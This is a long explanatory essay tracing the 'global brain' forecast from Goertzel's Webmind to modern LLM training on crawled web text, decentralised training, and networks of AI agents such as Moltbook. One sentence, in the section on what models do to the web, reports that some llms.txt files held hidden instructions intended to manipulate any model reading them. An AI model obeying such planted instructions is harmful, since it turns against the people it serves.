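The single-mind claim is "not met", since the internet has not become one autonomous intelligence. The performance claim is "partly met", because people can now converse with programs that have learned from a large part of the web. This is close to what Goertzel wanted from AI Engine 1.0, but other companies built these programs, about twenty years late. The route claim is "not met", because those companies did not use his design and their programs did not turn the internet into a mind.

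### Why the company closed

Webmind operated from one investment to the next. The first, in early 1998, came from the family of Lisa Pazer, a former Wall Street analyst and one of the six founders, and was enough for a few months. Wealthy people who read about the company in the *Wall Street Journal* invested next. A small Chicago investment firm followed, and Andy Siciliano, who had run foreign exchange at the bank UBS, became chief executive and a major investor. One partner at the Chicago firm told clients that Webmind would give them a good story for cocktail parties, whether it made them rich or turned out to be a swindle. Goertzel's account doesn't give the total raised.

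In the summer of 2000, a foreign media company agreed to invest in Webmind. It withdrew after eight months of negotiation. By then, the crash in internet shares had ruined many of Webmind's likely customers. A replacement deal collapsed when a minor scandal about one investor reached the news. Webmind had large debts and little income, and could not pay its staff.

The technical problems were serious too. The first version to combine all the modules, finished at the start of 2001, had hundreds of settings that affected one another. It was also hundreds of times too slow to teach, which made it harder to run the many experiments needed to find good settings. The program had more than 750,000 lines of code. One of the Brazilian engineers had just rewritten the most important part in about 5,000, and Goertzel expected similar changes to make the program several orders of magnitude faster.

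Goertzel thought the company would have survived if the media company had not pulled out, though he called it a cop-out to blame everything on luck. He also blamed poor marketing, the lack of an attractive product and weak cooperation between researchers and the people who sold their work. He denied that slow progress on AI had to end the company, noting that the much older Cyc project still had funding.

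By Goertzel's account, his staff disagreed about the project. Some employees outside the AI group resented the time and money spent on a thinking machine, while engineers on the project thought it ridiculous to stop. Two employees found the AI Engine too complicated and left to build simpler thinking machines alone, one of them in three months. Goertzel was looking for new investors when he wrote this, so he had a strong reason to present the work as nearly complete.

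Webmind closed in April 2001 for lack of money, but that doesn't explain why it never built a thinking machine, since Goertzel has worked on similar designs for another twenty-five years without producing one.

### OpenCog and SingularityNET

Several dozen of the AI staff kept working unpaid for a time. Goertzel then ran a new company, Novamente, and in 2008 started OpenCog, an open-source project. He was leading both when Dambrot (2011) interviewed him for *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source*. OpenCog kept much of Webmind's design, including the network of nodes and links, the numbers for strength and confidence, and the allocation of attention by importance.

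The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 3* credits Goertzel with coining the term *artificial general intelligence*, for AI that is at least as capable as people in every area. He did more than anyone to popularise the term, but the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997. Shane Legg, who had worked at Webmind, suggested it to Goertzel independently of Gubrud. Legg later co-founded DeepMind, which took a very different approach based on programs that learn from experience.

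In 2017 Goertzel helped found SingularityNET, an online marketplace where AI programs with different owners can sell services to people and to one another. It records payments on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share. That December the project raised $36 million in about a minute by selling digital tokens, which shows strong demand from speculators but is little evidence of the technology's quality. In 2024 it joined two similar projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, in the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance. Ocean Protocol left in October 2025.

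Info-Tech Research Group's *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over* describes Goertzel as head of both the SingularityNET Foundation and the OpenCog Foundation. In *Decentralized AI Is the Future*, an undated UX Magazine interview, he said the alliance had released an early version of its own blockchain to developers and would open a test network "early next year". These are the project leader's own plans and claims, and they do not show that many people use the marketplace. None of the leading AI models of 2026 came from SingularityNET or OpenCog.

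He also said in the interview that Hyperon, the new version of OpenCog, could now spread a large store of knowledge over many machines. Webmind had run into that problem in 1998, when its engineers found that making one network of nodes work across several computers was a very big job in itself.

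## What happened instead: web text and data centres produced trained models

Ben Goertzel wanted the internet itself to become a thinking machine. The companies that later built conversational programs used it mostly as a source of text, copying its pages into their own data centres and training models on them. A *trained model* gets its numerical weights from a body of text called its *training corpus*, much of which began as pages that people had written for other people.

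### From a web page to training text

Programs called *crawlers* collect web pages, including personal ones, by following links from page to page. Common Crawl, a non-profit founded in 2007, runs the best-known public crawler and gives its copies away. Its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, all fetched within two weeks. About a third of the addresses were new to the crawler. Large companies also run their own crawlers.

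Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a report on the model of the same name, gives unusually full figures for what happened to the pages collected by the company's own crawler.

| Stage | Pages left |
|---|---|
| Crawled | 1.2 trillion |
| After filters for adult, blocked and other unwanted pages | 794 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 423 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 190 billion |

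Software first extracts the text from the page about the dog, leaving out menus and other clutter. It finds exact copies by computing a short fingerprint of each text and comparing the fingerprints. Near-copies are harder to find, because comparing every pair among 423 billion pages would take about 9 × 10<sup>22</sup> comparisons.

The usual solution is MinHash, which breaks each page into short overlapping runs of words. It defines the similarity of two pages as the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two pages combined. It then gives every possible run a random-looking number and keeps only the smallest number on each page. Each run in the two pages is equally likely to have the smallest number, so the chance that both pages keep the same number equals their similarity. Repeating this with different numberings gives each page a short list of numbers,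 and the program compares only pages whose lists partly match. Microsoft AI treated a similarity of 0.8 as duplication.

Duplicate text harms training because a model trained many times on the same text tends to memorise it instead of learning something more general. The web is full of duplicates. Removing them from the collection for *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model whose corpus came mostly from Common Crawl, cut it from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion.

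In the last and harshest filter, Microsoft's software scored pages for qualities such as accuracy, good writing and educational value, and discarded the bottom 70% of the English ones. A chatty page about somebody's dog could easily fail. After further checks, 4.6 billion general English pages remained out of 73.4 billion, about one in sixteen, though scientific and programming pages went through a separate process. The corpus is therefore far from a fair sample of what people put online, but selection does seem to improve the models trained on it. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which describes a public collection of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, reports that each round of cleaning produced better test models.

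### Learning from the next token

Engineers then split the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. An average English token is about three-quarters of a word. Engineers usually build the vocabulary of tokens by starting with single bytes and repeatedly merging the pair that occurs together most often. Microsoft's model has a vocabulary of 200,019 tokens.

During training, the model takes in the tokens so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The page already contains the correct next token, and the error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. A confident mistake therefore produces a much larger error than a hesitant one.

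Suppose the page reads "my dog is too big to fit in a teacup", the vocabulary splits "teacup" into "tea" and "cup", and the model has processed the text through "tea".

| Possible next token | Probability | Push on its score |
|---|---|---|
| cup (correct) | 0.20 | +0.80 |
| pot | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| room | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| all others together | 0.40 | −0.40 |

The error is −ln 0.20, or about 1.6. The push on the right token is one minus its probability, and the push on each wrong token is minus its probability. Backpropagation then calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and the training procedure moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If the model later gives "cup" a probability of 0.70, the error is under 0.4 and the push on it is only 0.30.

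Text supplies a right answer at every position without anyone having to label it, because the author has already written the next word. Bollen and Heylighen's learning links had no such answers. A click reveals which of ten links a reader picked, but not whether a better one existed. The sentence about the teacup also contains a small piece of the common sense that Heylighen and Bollen had expected the web's users to provide.

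Training a model to predict words can teach it more than spelling and grammar. Learning these reduces its prediction error quickly, but after that the error falls further only if the model captures more of what the text is about. For instance, a program that can add will predict a page of worked sums much more accurately than one that can't.

In practice, the procedure averages the corrections from many pages before it changes the weights. DeepSeek (2026), the Chinese company behind the V4 models, used up to 94.4 million tokens for each update of its larger model and 33 trillion tokens in all. That is about 350,000 updates.

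### From eight million pages to thirty trillion tokens

The early corpora depended on people's votes to select text. For GPT-2, in 2019, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI wanted pages that somebody had found worth reading, so they collected those linked in Reddit posts with at least three points from other users. This gave them about eight million documents, totalling 40 gigabytes of text.

For GPT-3, in 2020, Tom Brown and colleagues took 60% of the training text from Common Crawl, 22% from an enlarged collection of pages linked on Reddit, 16% from books and 3% from Wikipedia (the figures are rounded). They cut 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl text to 570 gigabytes, partly with a program trained to recognise good pages from examples that included the Reddit collection. Readers' choices thus helped to build a language model, by helping to select its training text rather than by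 linking pages to each other.

The table lists some of the largest corpora whose size developers have published, plus a smaller, recent corpus. The figures for Meta's Llama models come from Import AI (2025), the figure for Qwen3 from *synthetic pretraining tracker*, and the figure for GLM-5 from Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up*.

| Model | Year | Tokens in the main training run |
|---|---|---|
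| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0.3 trillion |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | about 15 trillion |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | 30 trillion |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | 36 trillion |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 28.5 trillion |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 2026 | 30 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 trillion |

Training corpora of published size grew about fiftyfold between 2020 and 2024, doubled by 2025 and have hardly grown since. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the sizes of their corpora, which may be larger. Growth may have slowed partly because good text is running short. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of public text, and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if their demand for text kept growing.

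### What the web didn't supply

It would be wrong to say that today's models are made of web pages and nothing else. General web pages are the largest part of the corpus of *Motif 3* (2026), but it also includes a lot of program code, mathematics, scientific text, and questions and answers written by other models. Microsoft AI added books and journals, some under agreements with publishers, and a store of 7.4 trillion tokens of code, most of it from the public part of the programming site GitHub. (Much of this is on the internet too, of course, though not as ordinary pages.)

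Developers disagree about training models on *synthetic* text, which other models generate. Microsoft used none in the main training run. The American company Arcee trained its Trinity Large model on 17 trillion tokens, of which, according to VentureBeat, more than 8 trillion were synthetic. Synthetic text is often a rewritten version of human text, so it still depends indirectly on the web.

After this first stage, a model continues whatever text it receives and may well answer a question with more questions. The next stage, *reinforcement learning*, rewards it for results. In the version DeepSeek used, the model attempts the same problem several times, and a program or another model scores each attempt. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average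 is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right attempts get an advantage of +1.7 and the wrong ones get −0.6. Training then makes the steps in the right attempts more likely.

A model can learn methods that appear nowhere in its corpus, provided that something can check the result, such as a test for software or a known answer to a sum. People still rate answers for qualities that are hard to check, such as tone and helpfulness.

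Reinforcement learning, however, only works if the model already succeeds sometimes. If all eight attempts fail, the average is zero, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing. Training on text has to bring the model to that point first. The web's contribution is therefore hard to express as a percentage, since the later stages produce much of the skill but depend on the earlier one.

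### Why the training happens in data centres

Goertzel expected the world's ordinary computers, joined over the internet, to power a thinking machine. Instead, companies have generally trained each large model in a single data centre full of tightly connected chips, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). Microsoft used about 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors in one cluster.

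The reason is the data traffic between chips. Each chip, or group of chips, works on different pages, and they must all combine their corrections before continuing. The Transformer newsletter article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes this happening several times a second. Microsoft's model has 962 billion weights, so at two bytes per weight, a full set of corrections is nearly 2 terabytes.

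A good home connection carries 100 megabits a second. Two terabytes are 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits, so one exchange takes 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. At 900 gigabytes a second, the rated speed of the links between Nvidia's H100 chips, the same exchange takes about 2 seconds. The exchanges for 350,000 updates would take nearly 1,800 years over the home connection and nine days over the fast link. Real data centres are faster still because they divide the updates among thousands of chips.

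Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) made a similar calculation for DeepSeek's previous model, which has 671 billion weights. It assumed a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second and four bytes per weight, and arrived at 5,000 years.

### Training over the open internet

Some engineers have nevertheless trained models over ordinary internet connections by making the machines communicate less. In DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps. The sites then combine their changes and start again from the result. This cuts the traffic by a factor of 500 with only a small loss of quality.

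The loss grows with the number of sites, because the copies become more different between exchanges. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. Epoch AI extended this trend to 10,000 sites and estimated that they would need about six times as much computing as a single data centre to get the same result.

The company Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens. The training ran on groups of data-centre chips on three continents, not on people's home computers. The groups worked for about 38 minutes, exchanged updates for 7, and repeated this until the end. The model was about as capable as one with 1.5 billion weights that Alibaba had trained in the usual way with a similar amount of computing.

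Reinforcement learning works better over the internet, since the machines can make their attempts independently and only have to send back the results. More than 800 machines contributed attempts to train Prime Intellect's next model, INTELLECT-2. The company went back to a central cluster for INTELLECT-3, a larger project.

At the end of 2025, the largest models trained from scratch over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computation that went into xAI's Grok 4. The gap was narrowing, because the computation used in internet training was growing twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest conventional runs. Epoch AI calculated that internet training would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued, but doubted that they would.

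Epoch AI considered the technical obstacles less serious than the difficulty of getting enough people to join. The largest volunteer project so far, Folding@home, simulated proteins on the computers of people who wanted to help medical research. At its peak, it could have trained a model on the scale of GPT-4 in about 100 days if communication between the computers had been no problem. Bitcoin runs on some $30 billion of computer equipment, enough for a very large training run by the standards of 2025, but the owners run it to earn money. A project to train a model on volunteers' computers would have to offer contributors something comparable.

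Large companies may also spread training over several sites, mainly because no single site can supply enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Such a network would belong to one company or a few partners and use its own high-capacity cables, so it would have little in common with Goertzel's world of idle home computers.

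### How capable the models are in late 2026

In June 2026 Microsoft AI reported that its model had scored 94.5% on the 2026 edition of AIME, a mathematics exam for the best American school pupils. All the web pages in the model's training corpus predated the exam, so it had probably not just memorised the answers. Microsoft also reported that the model completed 52.8% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which involve repairing and adding to real software. Microsoft compared it with Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet 4.6, so these are not the best scores of the year.

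DeepSeek judged its V4-Pro model to be three to six months behind the leading models in reasoning. Before its later training stages and without a search engine, the model answered about 55% of the short factual questions in one standard test, almost twice its predecessor's score. Training on 33 trillion tokens evidently still leaves a model unable to recall many ordinary facts, which is one reason companies connect models to search engines.

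By the autumn the gap had apparently closed further. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro (Willison, 2026), which in Moonshot's own tests was about level with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the leading models of Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies tend to choose tests on which their products do well, so the claim needs independent checks. Moonshot promised to publish the model's weights by 4 November 2026, which would let anyone with enough hardware run it.

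### What the models do to the web

Models now write part of the web, which makes it a less reliable source for training new ones. Graphite, a marketing company, ran a detection program on a sample of 65,000 English articles from Common Crawl. The program classified about half of those published since late 2024 as mostly machine-written. Detectors make mistakes, and few people may read these articles, but those who assemble training corpora take the problem seriously. Microsoft AI used its own detector and had people look for websites full of machine-written text, and DeepSeek removed pages that looked mass-produced.

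DeepSeek wanted to reduce the risk of *model collapse*. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that when they trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before, rare patterns disappeared first and the text eventually turned into nonsense. A simple example shows why. If you draw *n* numbers from a bell curve, fit a new curve to them, draw *n* numbers from the new curve, and so on, the variance is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/*n* each round, because a small sample tends to miss the extremes. With 100 numbers per round, an average of 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds.

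On the web, by contrast, new pages join the old ones instead of replacing them. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that models avoided collapse when the original human text stayed in the training data. Arcee's use of 8 trillion synthetic tokens also suggests that selected machine text can be useful. The more likely harm is that human text becomes harder to find.

Website owners have begun to restrict crawlers. They usually do this with a file called robots.txt, which lists the parts of a site that crawlers should avoid. Compliance is voluntary, though Microsoft AI says its crawler respects the file. Shayne Longpre and colleagues studied C4, a widely used corpus, and found that in the year from 2023 to 2024, robots.txt files had come to forbid the use of more than a quarter of the text from its most important sources. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which carries traffic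 for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. It calculated that Anthropic's crawler was fetching about 38,000 pages for every visitor Anthropic sent back.

Other sites publish a file named llms.txt, which is meant to describe the site to language models. Common Crawl found 584,107 of these files in its July 2026 crawl. Two thirds came from a single plug-in, so many site owners may not know they have one. A few contained hidden instructions intended to manipulate any model that read them.

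Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl had 12% fewer pages and 16% fewer hosts than its July 2025 crawl, which covered 2.42 billion pages from 47.6 million hosts (Vaughan, 2025, *July 2025 Crawl and Web Graphs*). Websites blocking the crawler could be responsible, but the announcements of the two crawls don't include a reason, and the size of a crawl also depends on how its operators set it up.

The clearest evidence that models affect what people write comes from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, as Vinge's system administrators once did on Usenet. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared it with similar sites in Russia and China, where few people could use ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was not yet much help. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative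 to those sites and forums. Experienced users and beginners both cut back. The number of questions had been falling slowly for years before that, but by the end of 2025 it was only a few thousand a month, down from about 200,000 at the peak in 2014.

A programmer who asks a chatbot usually gets an answer faster, and often a more patient one. But the exchange stays private, so neither the next person with the same problem nor an independent crawler can find it. The company that runs the chatbot may keep the exchange and learn from it.

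Wikipedia has lost readers more gradually. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, reported in October 2025 that visits by people had fallen by about 8% in a year. It blamed search engines and chatbots that give answers directly, and the popularity of video. Crawler traffic had risen. The foundation worries that fewer visitors will mean fewer volunteers and donations, which seems reasonable, since most editors presumably began as readers.

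### A model as collective knowledge

Perhaps the global brain did arrive, as the models themselves. The best case for something like this is *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, a 2025 article in *Science* by the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. They don't use the term "global brain".

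They think it is a mistake to regard large models as intelligent agents. In their view, a model belongs with writing, print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use what other people know. A market price condenses the decisions of many buyers and sellers into one number, and a model condenses an enormous amount of text into its weights. Both are useful because they leave out detail. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. Farrell and Shalizi restate the position in *AI as Social Technology*, where they call it a category error to see such models as self-motivated agents in the making.

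This describes the first stage of training very well. It also explains the dispute over web crawlers. Farrell and colleagues point out that the people who produce information and those who distribute it need each other, but one group wants a high price and the other a low one. They describe something much closer to H. G. Wells's planetary memory than to a planetary mind.

Unlike the members of a network, the people whose text trained a model take no part when it is used. A market responds to events because its members are still taking part. When a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises within hours, and manufacturers around the world use less of it without knowing why. When a chatbot drafts a letter, the thousands of earlier applicants can't object, add something they forgot or learn from the new applicant, and the model would work just as well if they had all died. In the forecasts of the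 1980s and 1990s, people were the living cells of the global brain, whereas a trained model needs them as authors beforehand and as customers afterwards.

People still contribute to these systems, as a defender of the forecasts could point out, because companies keep retraining their models and a model with a search engine can retrieve this morning's news. But those contributions are absorbed slowly, and the company decides how to use them. Most authors never learn that a model has used their page.

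The argument's weaker claim is that models only summarise and rearrange what people have written. This was already doubtful in 2025, and reinforcement learning has made it more so. A model that learns by trial and error which proofs pass a checker learns from the checker as well as from its training text. Many models now also use software tools over many steps, which a library catalogue cannot do.

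Farrell and colleagues have better support for their warning that models may make culture more uniform, because models are most accurate about what is common in their corpus and least accurate about what is rare. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser tested a version of this in 2024. They asked about 300 people to write very short stories and offered some of them ideas from GPT-4. On average, readers preferred the stories written with GPT-4's help, but those stories were also more alike. If millions of people consult one model, their mistakes become correlated and no longer cancel out, as the errors in the guesses about the ox did.

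## Networks of AI agents as a late form of the forecast

An *AI agent* is a trained model that takes actions with software tools over many steps, such as searching the web, or writing a program and fixing it when it fails. Unlike the software agents that Heylighen and Bollen wanted in 1996, today's agents can write to one another in ordinary language and divide up a job. Some researchers think that large numbers of agents communicating over the internet could become more intelligent together than any of them is alone. The period Vinge gave for his forecast runs to 2030, so his forecast for networks could still come true this way.

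This forecast differs from the older ones because each node in the network is already a trained model. The nodes were people in Russell's forecast and web pages in Heylighen and Bollen's, and both forecasts relied on the connections to make the whole superhuman. An AI agent can pass difficult exams without being connected to any other agent. If one model becomes superhuman by itself, that is Vinge's first route, AI without a network. Only abilities that the agents have together, and that none of them has alone, should be attributed to the network.

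### A patchwork of limited agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind give the most detailed argument. They start from the unevenness of current models, which can reason at PhD level about a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. If agents have different strengths, a network that sends each task to the right agent might manage everything people routinely do before any single agent can. They call this *patchwork AGI*. They cite a 2019 paper that Ben Goertzel co-wrote as one of the precursors, so the idea has a direct link to the 1990s.

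Their example is a financial report. Agent A takes the job and asks agent B to search for news and company filings. Agent C extracts the revenue and profit figures from the filings, agent D runs a program to analyse the trends, and agent A writes the summary. Standard message formats let agents from different companies find and use one another. Cost would encourage this division of labour, because the best model is too expensive for most jobs and firms prefer a cheaper one that is good enough.

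Tomašev and colleagues also think that agents can coordinate better than people. Agents exchange information quickly, many are copies of the same model, and one coordinator can deal with every member directly, without layers of managers. Collective intelligence may therefore grow with the number of agents and how densely they are connected, if there is enough computing power. It could grow gradually, or jump when somebody introduces a better program for distributing work. Such a program would be a more specific version of Bostrom's missing ingredient.

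However, the financial report is a weak example. Agent D is the only one that can run programs because nobody gave the others that tool. A single capable agent with all the tools could probably write the report alone. Individual agents have also improved since the paper appeared. The paper cites a finding that most models could not reliably complete software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. The research organisation METR put one model at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). Combining models adds less when each has fewer gaps, although specialised agents may still be cheaper.

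Agents with different owners also bring back the conflict of interest that Heylighen and Campbell described. Tomašev and colleagues want to contain it with a regulated market, in which agents have verified identities and pay deposits that they lose if they misbehave. They also propose a fee for adding text to a shared database. The fee would be high for text that is 95% redundant, because redundant text makes searching slower and less accurate for everyone else, and low for new information. They propose these rules mainly for safety, but a network of rivals would need something similar to work at all. They admit that careful agents might lose business to careless ones, since safety checks take time and money.

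### Intelligence that grows like a city

James Evans had already helped Farrell compare large models with markets and libraries. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), who all work with Google, argue more broadly that it is almost certainly wrong to expect a single enormous mind that improves itself without limit. They cite Vinge's 1993 paper for the idea of the singularity, but one of his four routes to it was a network together with its users, which is close to their own view.

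They argue that intelligence has always advanced by forming larger social units. Language let each generation build on the last, and writing and bureaucracy then stored knowledge outside any one person's head. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand how they affected the whole economy, so the accounting system was in a sense more intelligent than he was.

Evans and other researchers found the same pattern inside single models. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The written reasoning often resembled a debate, with one voice proposing an answer and another objecting to it, and strengthening this pattern made the models more accurate. Nobody had trained them to debate, but the pattern becomes more common when training rewards only correct answers.

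This evidence partly undermines the case for networks, because a model that can hold the debate by itself gets the benefit without sending any messages. Evans and colleagues reply that one conversation is a poor substitute for an organisation with specialists, a hierarchy and several discussions at once. They imagine an agent that meets a hard problem, copies itself, gives each copy part of the work and recombines the results. A copy that gets stuck could make further copies.

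Evans and colleagues expect eight billion people to interact with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions, in a society whose intelligence grows "like a city". People remain active members, as in the original global brain. In a patchwork AGI, by contrast, they might only do odd jobs that the agents assign them. Evans and colleagues write that the intelligence explosion is in a real sense already here, but they give no date or measure for the rest of it. Their performance claim is "not testable" for the same reason as Heylighen's later definition of the global brain.

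Neither paper claims that a network of AI agents would form a single mind. Evans and colleagues reject the idea outright. Tomašev and colleagues accept that some groups of agents may have goals of their own, as companies do, but they describe a patchwork AGI as a "state of affairs" rather than an entity.

### Two million agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in late January 2026, came close to testing what agents do when nobody organises them. It resembles Reddit, except that only AI agents may join. The home page soon listed 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). Many of the agents worked as personal assistants or programmers for their owners and posted on the side. Evans and colleagues called the site an embryonic glimpse of the future they had in mind.

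*Autoreflection* (2026) recounts that some technology journalists went further and announced the arrival of human-level AI, but within days journalists were reporting that people could operate the accounts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) explains that anyone with an access key could post under the name of any registered agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several of the most widely shared screenshots, which had led to headlines about conscious machines. Some came from people's marketing accounts, and others showed posts that had never appeared on the site.

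The famous posts are therefore worthless as evidence about machines. Statistics for the whole site are more useful, because a few hoaxes hardly change an average over a million posts. But these statistics can also mislead if people steered a large share of the accounts, and nobody knows how large that share was.

Some statistics of AI agent networks resemble those of human communities. Several studies found that a few agents and posts got most of the attention. In one of these studies, cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of the upvotes. Like bursts in network traffic, such inequality is common in systems that have no mind, so it is weak evidence of collective intelligence.

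### Whether the agents influenced one another

The members of a network can think together only if they change what they do in response to one another. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) looked for such changes in Moltbook's first weeks. The study used a program that turns each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists.

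Li, Li and Zhou tested whether posts influenced the agents that commented on them. They compared an agent's 20 posts before each comment with its 20 posts after it, to see whether the later ones were more like the post it had commented on. The average change in similarity was about zero, and it was hardly different for random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on.

They tested the effect of votes in a similar way. They divided each agent's posts into groups of ten and checked whether each group was more like the most popular 30% of the previous group than like the least popular 30%. It was not, and randomly shuffling the votes gave almost the same result. The site also had no lasting leaders, since the few most influential agents changed from day to day.

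The likely reason is that posting on Moltbook doesn't change the model's weights. Only the notes in an agent's memory can carry anything over from one discussion to the next. The links in Bollen and Heylighen's far simpler network of nouns did change with use.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *MoltNet*. They followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that the agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them on others. The two results may be compatible, because an agent could follow a community's customs while posting there and still keep its usual subjects. But "no influence" is too strong a conclusion given this disagreement. Li, Li and Zhou also treated every account as an agent, although people could post through these accounts.

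The same three researchers and four others then tested directly whether Moltbook was more intelligent than its members. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, define collective intelligence by the condition

*g*(*f*<sub>1</sub>, …, *f*<sub>*n*</sub>, *I*) > max *f*<sub>*i*</sub>,

where *f*<sub>*i*</sub> is the result that agent *i* gets alone, *I* is the way the agents interact and *g* is the group's result. The group has to beat its best member and not just its average one.

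Their own agents, disguised as ordinary members, posted tasks on the site and then stayed out of the discussion. The hardest tasks included questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test. Others required an agent to combine facts from several comments, and the easiest asked agents to continue a count. On the hardest questions, the site did far worse than leading models working alone. Most of the easier posts got no reply, even when the task was only to count. The agents that did respond often combined the facts correctly, so the main problem was that so few took part.

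This shows that two million capable agents do not become a collective intelligence just by sharing a site. It doesn't show that they never could, because they had no reason to answer exam questions. A question posted without a reward on a busy human forum might not do much better. Moltbook still had commercial value. Meta acquired it, according to a March 2026 Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

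### Teams against single agents

Engineers usually give a team of agents a common task and a way to divide it, which Moltbook lacked. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared such teams with single agents in 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents had the same instructions, tools and total computing budget. The teams followed four designs. In the first, one agent directed the rest. In the second, all the agents debated, and the third combined these two approaches. In the fourth, the agents never communicated, and their answers were joined at the end.

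The table gives the single agents' average success rate and how much better or worse the teams did, relative to that rate.

| Type of task | Single agent | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line computing | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
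| Planning in the game *Minecraft* | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Across all tasks and designs, teams did 0.3% worse on average than single agents, but results varied widely. Financial analysis is easy to divide, since one agent can study regulation while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. Making a wall in *Minecraft* is harder to divide. A single agent looks up the recipe, places the six blocks and makes the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent's work was necessary.

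Even in finance, where teams of agents succeeded, most of the best team's gain was possible without communication. The worst design, whose agents never communicated, still gained 57%, about two-thirds as much as the best, just from having several agents cover more ground.

Kim and colleagues also found that using a team stopped improving results once a single agent could do about 45% of the tasks. Messages use up part of the agents' budget, and a strong agent leaves few mistakes for the others to correct. If this rule is right, better models will gain less from teamwork on any given task. Yang and Shi (2026) point out in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* that the statistical effect behind the rule disappears under a stricter test, so the evidence for it is not very firm.

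In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), teams of agents that all used the same model generally improved as they grew, up to a best size, and then got worse. The text they processed rose with the square of the number of agents, as it would if every agent read what all the others wrote, so ten times as many agents would process a hundred times as much text. These results count against the hope that intelligence will keep growing with the number of agents and the connections between them. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes.

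Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. In about 7,950 simulated conversations, another model played the customer. In the team, one agent talked to the customer, a second used the database and a third advised on company policy. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed the basic checks, and tied in the other. The average loss in the main analysis was 28 percentage points.

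That loss is partly a result of how Yang and Shi built the team, as they report. The agent that planned the work never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and about three-quarters of its orders to change a record were not carried out exactly as written. When they used a different simulated customer, the tie became a 10-point win for the team. When they removed the limit on computing, the team at best matched the single agent, and generated 5.5 times as much text to do so. Although the experiment is good evidence against this team, it is weaker evidence against teams in general.

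Companies have reported large gains from teams of AI agents that use many times more computing than a single agent. The extra computing may be worth paying for if someone only wants an answer. But unless the single agent gets the same amount of computing, the comparison can't separate the effect of communication between agents from the effect of more computing.

### Seven hundred agents with one aim

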